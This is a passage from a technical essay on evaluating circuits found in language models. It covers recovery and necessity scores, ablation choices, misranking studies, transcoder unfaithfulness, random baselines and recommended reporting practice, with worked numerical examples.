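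Drori's post cites earlier work in which similar searches found circuits for vision tasks in networks with random weights. A commenter on the post responded that searching through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but that this doesn't make the shape of a real screw uninformative. The argument is sound, because a search that can build a working circuit from unrelated parts hasn't necessarily done so in a particular case. But because it can, finding a working circuit is only weak evidence about how the model works. Stronger evidence has to come from something the search didn't optimize, such as the nodes' activations in the intact model.

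That evidence can be ambiguous too. Drori checked whether circuits contained the 20 nodes that did the most harm when ablated individually, and every circuit examined did badly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they mainly keep other activations in their normal range. If so, it might be reasonable to leave them out of an explanation.

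Two circuits can also describe the same mechanism without containing the same connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuits non-unique when at least two different ones perform a task nearly as well as the full model. It measures their overlap as the number of connections they share divided by the number in either. Low overlap can have a harmless cause. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that if a model has redundant pathways for one computation, small differences in the data can change which one a pruning algorithm keeps. Redundancy can't explain the same-gender failures as easily, because those circuits gave a different answer from the model.

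### Olah's toy model

Pruning keeps some of a model's own parts. Researchers can also replace a layer with a simpler network, called a transcoder, and study that instead. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can produce the right output using a different calculation than the layer does.

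The original layer in the example computes absolute values. It has two neurons for each input number xᵢ, one active when xᵢ is positive and the other when it is negative:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ) = |xᵢ|

Each output therefore depends on only one input. In the training data, each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the same features as the layer's own neurons.

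Olah then made one particular input common. In 5% of the training examples, x was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The original layer treats p like any other input and computes each absolute value separately. The transcoder, however, learned an extra feature that recognizes p and outputs the whole answer at once:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Here λ and b are constants learned in training. If λ is 1 and b is 2, for example, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1 when x is p, so the feature outputs exactly (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). If only one or two of the first three inputs are 1 and the others are 0, it outputs all zeros. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three inputs also shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

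Training favours this solution because it penalizes active features as well as errors. Both methods give the right output for p, but the layer's own method needs three active features, one for each non-zero input, while the new method needs only one. Olah found that whether such a feature forms depends on how often p is repeated multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The two methods give different results for inputs close to p. If x is (1, 0.9, 1, 0, 0, …), the original layer outputs x unchanged. With the constants above and no other features active, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, …), because lowering one input lowers the sum that determines all three outputs. A score averaged over the training data would barely reflect this error, since p is common there but inputs close to it are rare.

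Olah tried to fix this by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, each of the layer's first three outputs depends only on its own input, but each of the transcoder's depends on all three inputs. Penalizing the difference between the two Jacobians removed the extra feature, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. An exact match may not be the right goal for real models, because their neurons often represent several things at once, and part of the Jacobian may be a side effect that a good explanation should leave out.

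Olah describes the note as very preliminary and suggests that the problem may be limited because a transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to predict the true activations after that layer. Similarly, two sorting programs would have little room to differ if their memory had to match after every step.

Cross-layer transcoders can differ more from the model's computation because their features can write directly to all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps. The transcoders could replace this chain with a sum of single-step rules that gave the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. In preliminary evidence from real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

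## Whether the higher-scoring circuit is the better one

Researchers often use recovery scores to choose between circuits. When they do, the ranking of the circuits matters more than the size of the percentages. Normalization can change the ranking, and even when it doesn't, the worse circuit can rank first.

### When normalization changes the order

If every circuit is tested on the same prompts and scored with the same reference values, a ratio of averages ranks the circuits in the same order as their average logit differences, or in the reverse order if the lower reference is above the upper. As with SAEs at a single site, changing the lower reference can't change which circuit comes first, as long as it stays below the upper one. Changing the ablation in the test run can change the order, because it changes the circuits' logit differences.

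The choice of lower reference can still change which circuits pass a threshold. Punzo and colleagues selected the smallest circuit that scored at least 85%. Suppose the model's average logit difference is 4, a circuit with 200 edges reaches 3.2, and one with 300 edges reaches 3.5. With a lower reference of 0, they score 80% and 87.5%, so only the larger circuit passes. With a lower reference of −4, they score 90% and about 94%, so both pass and the rule selects the smaller one.

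Which circuit scores higher can depend on whether the score is a ratio of averages or an average of ratios. For example, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the lower reference is 0 for both. Circuit A reaches 3.6 and 0.1, and circuit B reaches 2 and 0.5. By the ratio of averages, A scores 82% and B scores 56%. By the average of ratios, A scores 55% and B scores 75%, because A's error of 0.4 on the second prompt lowers the score more than B's error of 2 on the first.

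For the same reason, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that comparing normalized scores between prompts doesn't show which prompt's circuit is better.

Ranking circuits by their distance from 100% can also reverse their order if some score above 100%. *MIB* found that, on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a method that learns which edges to keep had the best CPR (the area under the curve of scores), 1.17, but a CMD (the area between the curve and 100%) of 0.20. The method with the best CMD, 0.05, had a CPR of 0.77.

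Part of that reversal comes from comparing different circuits. *MIB* calculates CPR on circuits built from the components with the highest positive scores, and CMD on circuits built from those with the largest absolute scores. If both were calculated on the same circuits, a CMD of 0.05 would imply a CPR of at least 0.95.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying suppressors. Suppose four components contribute −4, +3, +3 and +2, for a total of 4. A method that correctly ranks them by magnitude adds the suppressor (−4) first, so its smallest circuit scores −100%, 200 points from the full model's 100%. A method that wrongly ranks the suppressor last starts at 75%, 25 points away. CMD can therefore favour the less accurate ranking, as the paper argues. But the circuit containing only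 the suppressor does behave very differently from the model, and CMD is meant to measure that difference.

The ablation used in a search can also affect the comparison. The *MIB* researchers trained a model to do IOI with a known circuit. Edge attribution patching identified that circuit's edges slightly better with average activations than with activations from matched prompts (0.78 compared with 0.73, where 1 is perfect). On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, its CMD was worse with averages (0.29) than with matched prompts (0.03). These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the *MIB* researchers expected circuits to score better when the search and the test used the same ablation.

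### Testing the order directly

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues tested whether a score picks the better of two circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit might match the model better just because it leaves less out.

Four of the 14 tasks had circuits that researchers had already found by hand: IOI, greater-than and acronym completion in GPT-2 small, and docstring completion in a four-layer attention-only model. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to carry out known computations.

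Each circuit had two scores. Faithfulness was the negative of the circuit's average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 validation prompts. Q was the percentage of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that matched the intact model's, including answers the model got wrong. For greater-than, Q was instead the percentage of predicted years that were later than the starting year. Q always used resample ablation, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt, while faithfulness used resample, mean or zero ablation.

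A pair counts as misranked if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

where F is faithfulness, B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the one with the lower Q. The misranking rate is the share of all pairs for which this happens. Ties stay in the total but don't count as misranked.

Geng and colleagues didn't convert the KL divergences to percentages. Dividing them all by the same corrupted run's divergence wouldn't have changed their order, so the results also apply to recovery scores based on average KL divergence.

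### Edited and discovered circuits

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited known or hand-found circuits at random instead of searching for new ones. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of each circuit's components with randomly chosen components from outside it, keeping its size fixed. Under resample ablation, KL misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks.

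Zero ablation usually made the rankings less reliable. On the greater-than task, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in the misranked pairs, the circuit that KL ranked higher had a Q about 26 points lower on average. In one InterpBench model, KL misranked 129 of 180 comparisons between the known circuit and an edited version, with an average loss of 61 points.

The best ablation depended on the task and the comparison. When Geng and colleagues compared the manually found IOI circuit with edited versions of it, KL divergence misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation but 3.9% under zero ablation.

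The misranking rate also depended on the output measure. Under zero ablation, the logit difference misranked 79% of pairs of edited IOI circuits, while KL misranked 20%. Overshoot may have contributed to the 79%, because Geng and colleagues treated a higher logit difference as better even when it exceeded the model's. Under resample ablation, the rates over all 14 tasks were similar, at 3.7% for KL, 6.1% for logit difference and 5.2% for the difference in probabilities.

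The second experiment used circuits from four automatic methods: edge attribution patching (EAP), a variant that averages gradients over blended inputs (EAP-IG), ACDC, and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task with different prompts or starting points, then compared circuits from the same method with each other. The table shows the KL misranking rates on the four language-model tasks.

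| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Under resample ablation, the rates pooled across the four methods were 18.0% for KL, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probabilities.

Agreement between the three measures was useful but not conclusive evidence of which circuit was better. Across the three ablations, all three measures ranked the better circuit higher in 5,220 comparisons and the worse one higher in 1,354, so they were right about 79% of the time when they agreed.

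### Restoring the model's own signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit's components, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement signals, even if it reproduces the model less well. To test this, they restored some of the signals that the circuit's components receive in the intact model.

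They selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered circuits, or of a discovered circuit and the known one. In every pair, the two circuits' Q differed by at least 0.5 points, and KL ranked the worse circuit higher on both the validation and the held-out prompts. Half the pairs came from resample ablation, and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. For each pair, the experiment went as follows:

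1. Run the intact model on each prompt and record its internal signals.
2. List the connections outside either circuit and group them by the component that receives them.
3. Choose about 80% of the groups at random. Wherever a circuit leaves out one of the chosen connections, feed in the intact model's signal for that prompt in place of the ablated value.
4. Recalculate both KL scores on the validation prompts and check whether the circuit with the higher original Q now ranks first. Make ten such attempts.
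5. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, choosing from within the first successful set at the previous level. If no set succeeded, choose from all the groups.
6. Test every successful set, unchanged, on the held-out prompts.

The circuits stayed the same throughout. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one set of restored signals corrected the order on both groups of prompts. Restoring 80% of the signal groups worked in 92 cases, and restoring 5% worked in 60. At the 5% level, the typical successful set restored signals to only one component, through 17 connections. The method succeeded in 49 of the 50 resampling cases, so even activations from real prompts can distort a comparison.

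This is good evidence that signals outside the circuits affected the order. It is weaker evidence that context distortion explains misranking in general, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per case and had no control for chance reversals. If a random set had a one-in-ten chance of reversing an order, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one reversal 99.5% of the time. The held-out prompts show that a reversal isn't specific to the validation prompts, but the same restored signals may reverse the order on both groups for reasons unrelated to distortion. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct order.

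Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals might also contain information the circuit couldn't compute by itself. They didn't recalculate Q after restoring the signals, so the experiment doesn't show that the restored versions reproduce the model's answers in the same order.

### How much the misrankings prove

Calling a pair misranked assumes that Q measures which circuit is better. But Q also compares outputs, and it uses resample ablation, so a misranking under zero ablation partly reflects the difference between the two ablations. Miller and colleagues, who treat the ablation as part of the task's definition, could reply that the two ablations test a circuit for different things.

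Even when both tests use resampling, KL divergence and answer agreement can favour different circuits. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats, but its top answer differs from the model's. A circuit that gives them 99% and 1% has the same top answer as the model, but a divergence of 1.57 nats. Answer agreement favours the second circuit, although the first is much closer to the model's probabilities.

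Many of the differences in Q were also small. For pairs of discovered circuits on the language-model tasks under resampling, the median loss from following KL was 0.67 points, and the loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. With 100 test prompts and three replacements for each, one changed answer usually moves Q by a third of a point, so the median loss is about two answers out of 300. Another set of test prompts might reverse the ranking of many of these pairs. The largest losses are harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, but most of them occurred under zero ablation, where the choice of Q matters more.

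The known and hand-found circuits are a further check on Q, since they should score high. The hand-found IOI circuit scored 99%, and the ten known InterpBench circuits scored between 97.3% and 100%. But the docstring circuit scored only 34%, and three of the four automatic methods found circuits that scored higher on average. On the docstring task, a higher Q means only that a circuit is better than others that mostly fail to reproduce the model's answers.

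A high Q doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either. In three InterpBench models, the circuits from EAP-IG had an average Q of 100%, slightly above the known circuits' 97.8%, 98.8% and 99.4%. Under zero ablation, KL ranked the known circuit higher in all 85 comparisons. These count as misrankings, although a researcher looking for the mechanism would have wanted that order. Geng and colleagues state that their results establish failures to rank circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism.

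Their strongest evidence is therefore the cases in which an edited circuit scored higher than the known one but reproduced far fewer of the model's answers. The results justify doubting the ranking of two discovered circuits with similar scores, although the misranking rates don't measure how often the higher-scoring circuit has the wrong mechanism.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

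A circuit can agree with a model on nearly every prompt without reproducing any of the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of them.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on prompts that the model got right and prompts that it got wrong. When the model was wrong, a circuit agreed only if it gave the same wrong answer. They tested the hand-made IOI circuit and three kinds of automatically found circuit, including ones from Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. All three automatic methods selected circuits to match the model's full output distribution, which did not directly reward correcting the model's errors. The results below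 use mean ablation and recovery scores based on the average logit difference.

| IOI circuit | Recovery score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, 26 heads | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

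There are only two possible answers, so the hand-made circuit chose the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. These correct choices hardly affect the circuit's average logit difference. If the model's logit difference were −0.5 on its errors and the circuit's were 1.5, the circuit's average over all prompts would rise by less than 0.02, or about 0.5% of the model's usual 3.56.

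In this table, the circuits with scores closest to 100% reproduced the most of the model's errors, but that pattern disappeared under resample ablation. With that method, the Edge Pruning circuits scored 100.2% and reproduced 17.6% of the errors, while the hand-made circuit scored 64.4% and reproduced 40.6%. The hand-made circuit also agreed with the model less often when the model was right (91.2%), so some of its matches on errors may have come from general inaccuracy.

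The docstring task gives a clearer reversal. Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit scored 101.7% and a 500-edge EAP-IG circuit scored 65.1%. The hand-made circuit agreed with the model on 77.1% of the prompts the model got right and 35.8% of those it got wrong, compared with 65.6% and 69.4% for the EAP-IG circuit. The model was wrong on about 35% of the prompts, so the EAP-IG circuit matched its answer more often overall, on about 67% of prompts compared with 62%.

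### Close calls and rare errors

Models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and a small inaccuracy in a circuit can reverse a near-tie. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer for which the model's preference was about equally strong. The hand-made IOI circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the matched correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors, so near-ties don't explain why it fails to reproduce the model's errors.

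Margins explain more of this gap on other tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of its right answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among right answers with margins matched to those of the errors, agreement was 46.7%. The circuit was therefore unreliable on close decisions in general, and no worse on errors than on equally close right answers.

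The rarity of errors isn't a complete explanation either. Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions that the researchers used to find its circuits, but a circuit with 1% of the edges agreed with 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On IOI, giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

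*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests also using CMD to explain undesirable behaviour. The Gemma circuits had a CMD of 0.055, close to the ideal of zero. We can't conclude from this that small circuits reproduce the model's errors, because CMD gives small circuits little weight and uses average logit differences.

### What the IOI circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's errors were random noise, which a researcher could reasonably leave unexplained. They searched for attention heads that would make the hand-made IOI circuit reproduce the errors, and added 63 head-position pairs to the original 26. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and lowered it from 99.34% to 98.93% on right answers.

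Adding more heads wasn't enough by itself. Random additions with a matched structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Pushing the output towards the repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, wasn't enough either. With the push set to give the same agreement on right answers, the original circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

The additions also revealed part of the cause of the errors. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The right answer is "Sara", but the model chooses "Courtney". The researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object word with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the extension had newly reproduced.

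Much of this effect passed through heads in the original circuit that normally stop the model from copying the repeated name. When the researchers held those heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object word therefore influences which name the model chooses, although it has no such role in the original account of the circuit. The experiment doesn't show which property of the word matters.

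The extension has more than three times as many head-position pairs as the original IOI circuit, so a researcher who wants only a short account of how GPT-2 small succeeds might still prefer the original. Comparing the two circuits also shows how little some common tests measure errors. Many studies test circuits only on prompts that the model gets right, as Punzo and colleagues did. The original does better on that test, even though it misses 86% of the model's errors. On all prompts, the extension would be ahead, but by only 31 answers in 26,000.

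## Checking and reporting a recovery score

Suppose a researcher claims that 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads account for most of its performance on IOI. On 100 new prompts, the model's average logit difference is 4, and swapping the repeated name changes it to −4. When the 20 heads keep their clean activations and the other 124 get activations from the swapped prompts, the logit difference is 3. The recovery score is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 87.5%.

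### Removing the circuit

The opposite test replaces the activations of the 20 heads and leaves the other 124 to run normally. Suppose the logit difference then falls to 1. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report a necessity score beside the recovery score:

necessity = (clean − circuit removed) / (clean − corrupted)

The necessity score is (4 − 1)/(4 + 4), or 37.5%.

If the heads' contributions added up, the two scores would be equal. The 20 heads can supply 7 of the 8 units by themselves, but removing them loses only 3, so the rest of the model can supply 5 without them. This suggests redundancy, such as backup heads. If the logit difference falls well below 1 when the other heads are held at their activations from the intact run, backups were compensating.

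Low recovery with high necessity would suggest that the circuit contains an essential step but lacks other steps that it depends on.

The necessity score is the same quantity as the "kill" score of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports "completeness", which is the recovery score of what remains after removing the circuit. A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0%, and the circuit in the example has 62.5%, which is 100% minus its necessity score.

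A search tends to do best on the score it optimizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with the default version of JuntaLearner on 15 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution, which ablates everything outside the circuit during its search, did better on recovery in 8 of them. JuntaLearner, which ablates the circuit itself, did better on kill in 12. A high score is therefore stronger evidence when the search didn't optimize that score.

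### Damage to other tasks

A circuit can also have a high necessity score because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. To account for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

If removing the 20 heads gives kill scores of 30%, 10% and −5% on three other tasks, the formula counts the −5% as zero so that improving one task can't offset damage to another. The average damage is then 13.3%, and the net score is 24.2%.

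On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its top-ranked heads overlapped between tasks more than twice as much as the top-ranked heads from patching each head individually.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar problem across six tasks and five models. With EAP-IG circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks but varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

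### Four further checks

The table continues the example with four more tests of the same claim.

| Test | Upper reference | Lower reference | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 4 | −4 | 3 | 87.5% |
| Average activations as replacements | 4 | 0 | 2.6 | 65% |
| 100 random sets of 20 heads, on average | 4 | −4 | −3.6 | 5% |
| New sentence templates | 3.5 | −3.5 | 2.1 | 80% |
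| Only the 60 connections claimed | 4 | −4 | 1.6 | 70% |

A second ablation uses averages from sentences with three different names. This also removes the signal that a name is repeated, which the clean and swapped prompts share. The recovery score falls to 65%, which suggests that the 20 heads get part of this signal from outside the circuit. The researcher can still claim that the heads carry most of the information about which name is repeated, but not that they detect the repetition by themselves.

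Seth and colleagues found larger differences. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for two tasks in six models. When they replaced activations outside each circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, the 12 circuits scored between 91% and 100%. When they used zeros instead, the scores ranged from 24% to 100%. They also tested a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 85% with corrupted activations and −261% with zeros. The negative score means that, with zeros outside the circuit, the model's refusal measure on harmful requests was lower than the intact model's on harmless ones. As with their IOI neuron circuit, the zeros themselves may account for some of that fall.

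Some tests are stricter than mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports early results in which just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy.

**Random circuits.** A random set of 20 heads recovers 5% on average, so the 87.5% depends on which 20 heads are kept. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than a random set would have a 1 in 101 chance of doing so. But this test is easy to pass, because random edges rarely form a complete path from the input to the output.

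The comparison is more informative when the random set resembles the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses random sets with the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs as the circuit. This matters because MLPs make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit, and removing an MLP may do far more damage than removing a head.

Large circuits also need to be compared with random circuits of the same size. Seth and colleagues' circuits kept 70% of each model's components, so a random circuit of that size also contained most of the model. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the circuit recovered 100% of the logit difference when activations from corrupted prompts replaced those outside the circuit, but its logit difference was only 1.2 times the random circuits' average.

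Even a well-matched random circuit is an unfair baseline for a circuit found by search, because searching favors circuits that score well by luck. If 1,000 circuits have equal true scores and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will appear about 16 points above average. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by repeating the entire selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the two labels within each pair of prompts are interchangeable. A circuit passes if its effect is unusually large compared with the effects from those repeats. According to the paper, passing doesn't show that the circuit is minimal or unique, or that the researcher has interpreted it correctly.

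**New prompts.** The original 100 prompts had new names but used the same templates as the search. The lower score on new templates, 80%, suggests that the circuit partly depends on the wording. Such tests should run in both directions where possible. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits identified in Pythia-1.4B with rarer tokens were 92% accurate on common tokens, but those identified with common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute the difference to the rarer-token circuits being larger and containing most of the common-token circuits' edges.

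They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference between mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components in six of the models. Their tests detected the difference in those models. Without such a control, a circuit could appear to transfer to new prompts only because the test isn't sensitive enough.

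**Exact connections.** The original test kept every connection leaving the 20 heads and gave a score of 87.5%. If the researcher's diagram shows only 60 of these connections, keeping just those 60 gives a score of 70%. Testing the exact connections can also show that they don't form a working circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits with the same number of connections in models with at least 160 million parameters. The ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while the EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so its top-ranked connections may not link to each other.

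### CircuitKIT's rules

Seth and colleagues built many of these checks into CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. Its scores are signed and unclipped, which made the refusal circuit's −261% visible. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also leave scores above 100% unclipped.

CircuitKIT does not score a case when its reference values are within a small tolerance, ε, of each other. Because ε affects which scores are valid, researchers should state it, report how many scores were invalid, and give the raw values for those cases.

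The library has six standard tests:

1. Recovery with activations from corrupted prompts
2. Recovery with zeros or averages
3. Stability, which compares circuits found from different samples of prompts
4. Robustness to paraphrases, distracting sentences and other changes to the prompts
5. Comparison with random circuits and with components chosen for their large weights
6. Generalization to a related task

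The stability results also need a baseline. In the tests on six models, circuits from different samples had an overlap of 0.80 to 0.92, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. Two random selections of 70% of the components would have an expected overlap of about 0.49/0.91, or 0.54. The circuits are therefore more stable than chance, but by less than the raw values suggest.

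Passing several tests still doesn't identify the mechanism. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the CD-T method produced a circuit that scored 89% with corrupted-prompt activations and 100% with zeros. CD-T's 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 heads that Seth and colleagues took as the known IOI circuit. But the circuit kept 70% of all components, so it could have included some of those heads lower in the ranking.

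### Ablating only part of the complement

The usual recovery test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so it can miss outside components whose effects cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into subcomponents and propose a stricter condition. The output should stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is fully or partly ablated.

Suppose two outside components contribute +2 and −2 to the logit difference. Ablating both leaves it unchanged, but ablating only the first lowers it by 2. If a test ablates random subsets, the logit difference will fall by 2 in about a quarter of the trials and rise by 2 in another quarter.

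For the 20-head circuit, the researcher could restore random groups of the other 124 heads to their clean activations. The logit difference is 3 with none restored and 4 with all restored. If each head slightly increased the logit difference, every combination would give a value between 3 and 4. Values such as 1.5 or 5.5 would reveal strong opposing effects that the circuit leaves out.

Random subsets can miss the worst combinations, so Bushnaq and colleagues also search for them with their adversarial optimizer. In their model, random settings raised the prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84 nats. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the intact model was 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. A uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the adversary must have made the model confidently wrong.

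An unrestricted adversary could break even a correct circuit. Suppose 1,000 unused components each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the logit difference, with a sign that varies randomly between prompts. Together they usually change it by only about 0.3. But an adversary choosing settings separately for each prompt could leave on just the 500 or so negative ones, which would lower the logit difference by 5 and reverse the model's answer.

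Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same settings for a whole batch of prompts. In this example, the most damaging shared settings for 128 prompts would lower the average logit difference by only about 0.35, because a component that lowers it on one prompt raises it on another. A serious flaw in the circuit would still show up, since it would affect many prompts in the same way.

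Their 40.2 came from an adversary with this restriction, so noise on individual prompts is unlikely to explain all of it. They consider their decomposition less robust than it should be, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest judging it by the ablations researchers would realistically perform. Anyone reporting such a test should also state the number of search steps, since the result depends heavily on it.

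### Is 85% enough?

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the gap, a threshold they take from Hanna and colleagues. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models represent gender, looks for the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of the original performance, so a circuit that scores 82% would pass only the second test.

A fixed percentage threshold allows a larger error when the gap is larger. With a gap of 8, an 85% threshold allows the logit difference to fall short by 1.2, which divides the odds of the right answer by 3.3. With a gap of 2, it allows a shortfall of 0.3, which divides the odds by 1.35.

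Recovery scores also have sampling error. If the 20-head circuit's logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across the 100 prompts, its average has a standard error of 0.2, or 2.5 percentage points of recovery. With the reference values held fixed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 92%, so the true score could be below 85%. This risk is greater if the researcher picks the smallest circuit that passes on the search prompts, because some circuits pass by luck and score lower on new prompts.

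Passing a recovery-score threshold doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. In *GKnow*, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for the pronoun task.

The right threshold also depends on the circuit's intended use. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to rank the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and then removed the 30% that each method ranked lowest. Methods with higher recovery scores tended to leave a less accurate model (rank correlation −0.78). For this one model and task, a higher recovery threshold would have tended to select worse methods for pruning.

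A shared threshold is useful for comparing the sizes of circuits tested the same way, but there is no good reason to treat 85% as the cutoff for faithfulness. It is better to decide before the search how large a raw error is acceptable, and to show how the score changes with circuit size.

### What to report

To reproduce a recovery score, another researcher needs to know:

- the model, the task, the number of prompts, and whether the search used the same prompts
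- the exact circuit, and whether the test kept whole components or only particular connections
- which activations the test replaced, what it replaced them with, and at which token positions
- the output measure, with raw values for both references and the circuit
- the averaging method, any excluded prompts, and any clipping

For the 20-head circuit, one sentence can cover most of this, with the heads themselves in an appendix:

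> We tested our 20-head circuit in GPT-2 small on 100 IOI prompts that we did not use to find it. The mean logit difference was 4.0 on the original prompts and −4.0 after we swapped the repeated name. When we kept all outputs of the 20 heads and gave the other 124 heads their swapped-prompt activations at every token position, the mean logit difference was 3.0, a recovery of 87.5% (95% CI 83% to 92%). We calculated recovery as an unclipped ratio of averages and excluded no prompts. When we instead gave the 20 heads their swapped-prompt activations, the mean logit difference was 1.0, a necessity score of 37.5%.
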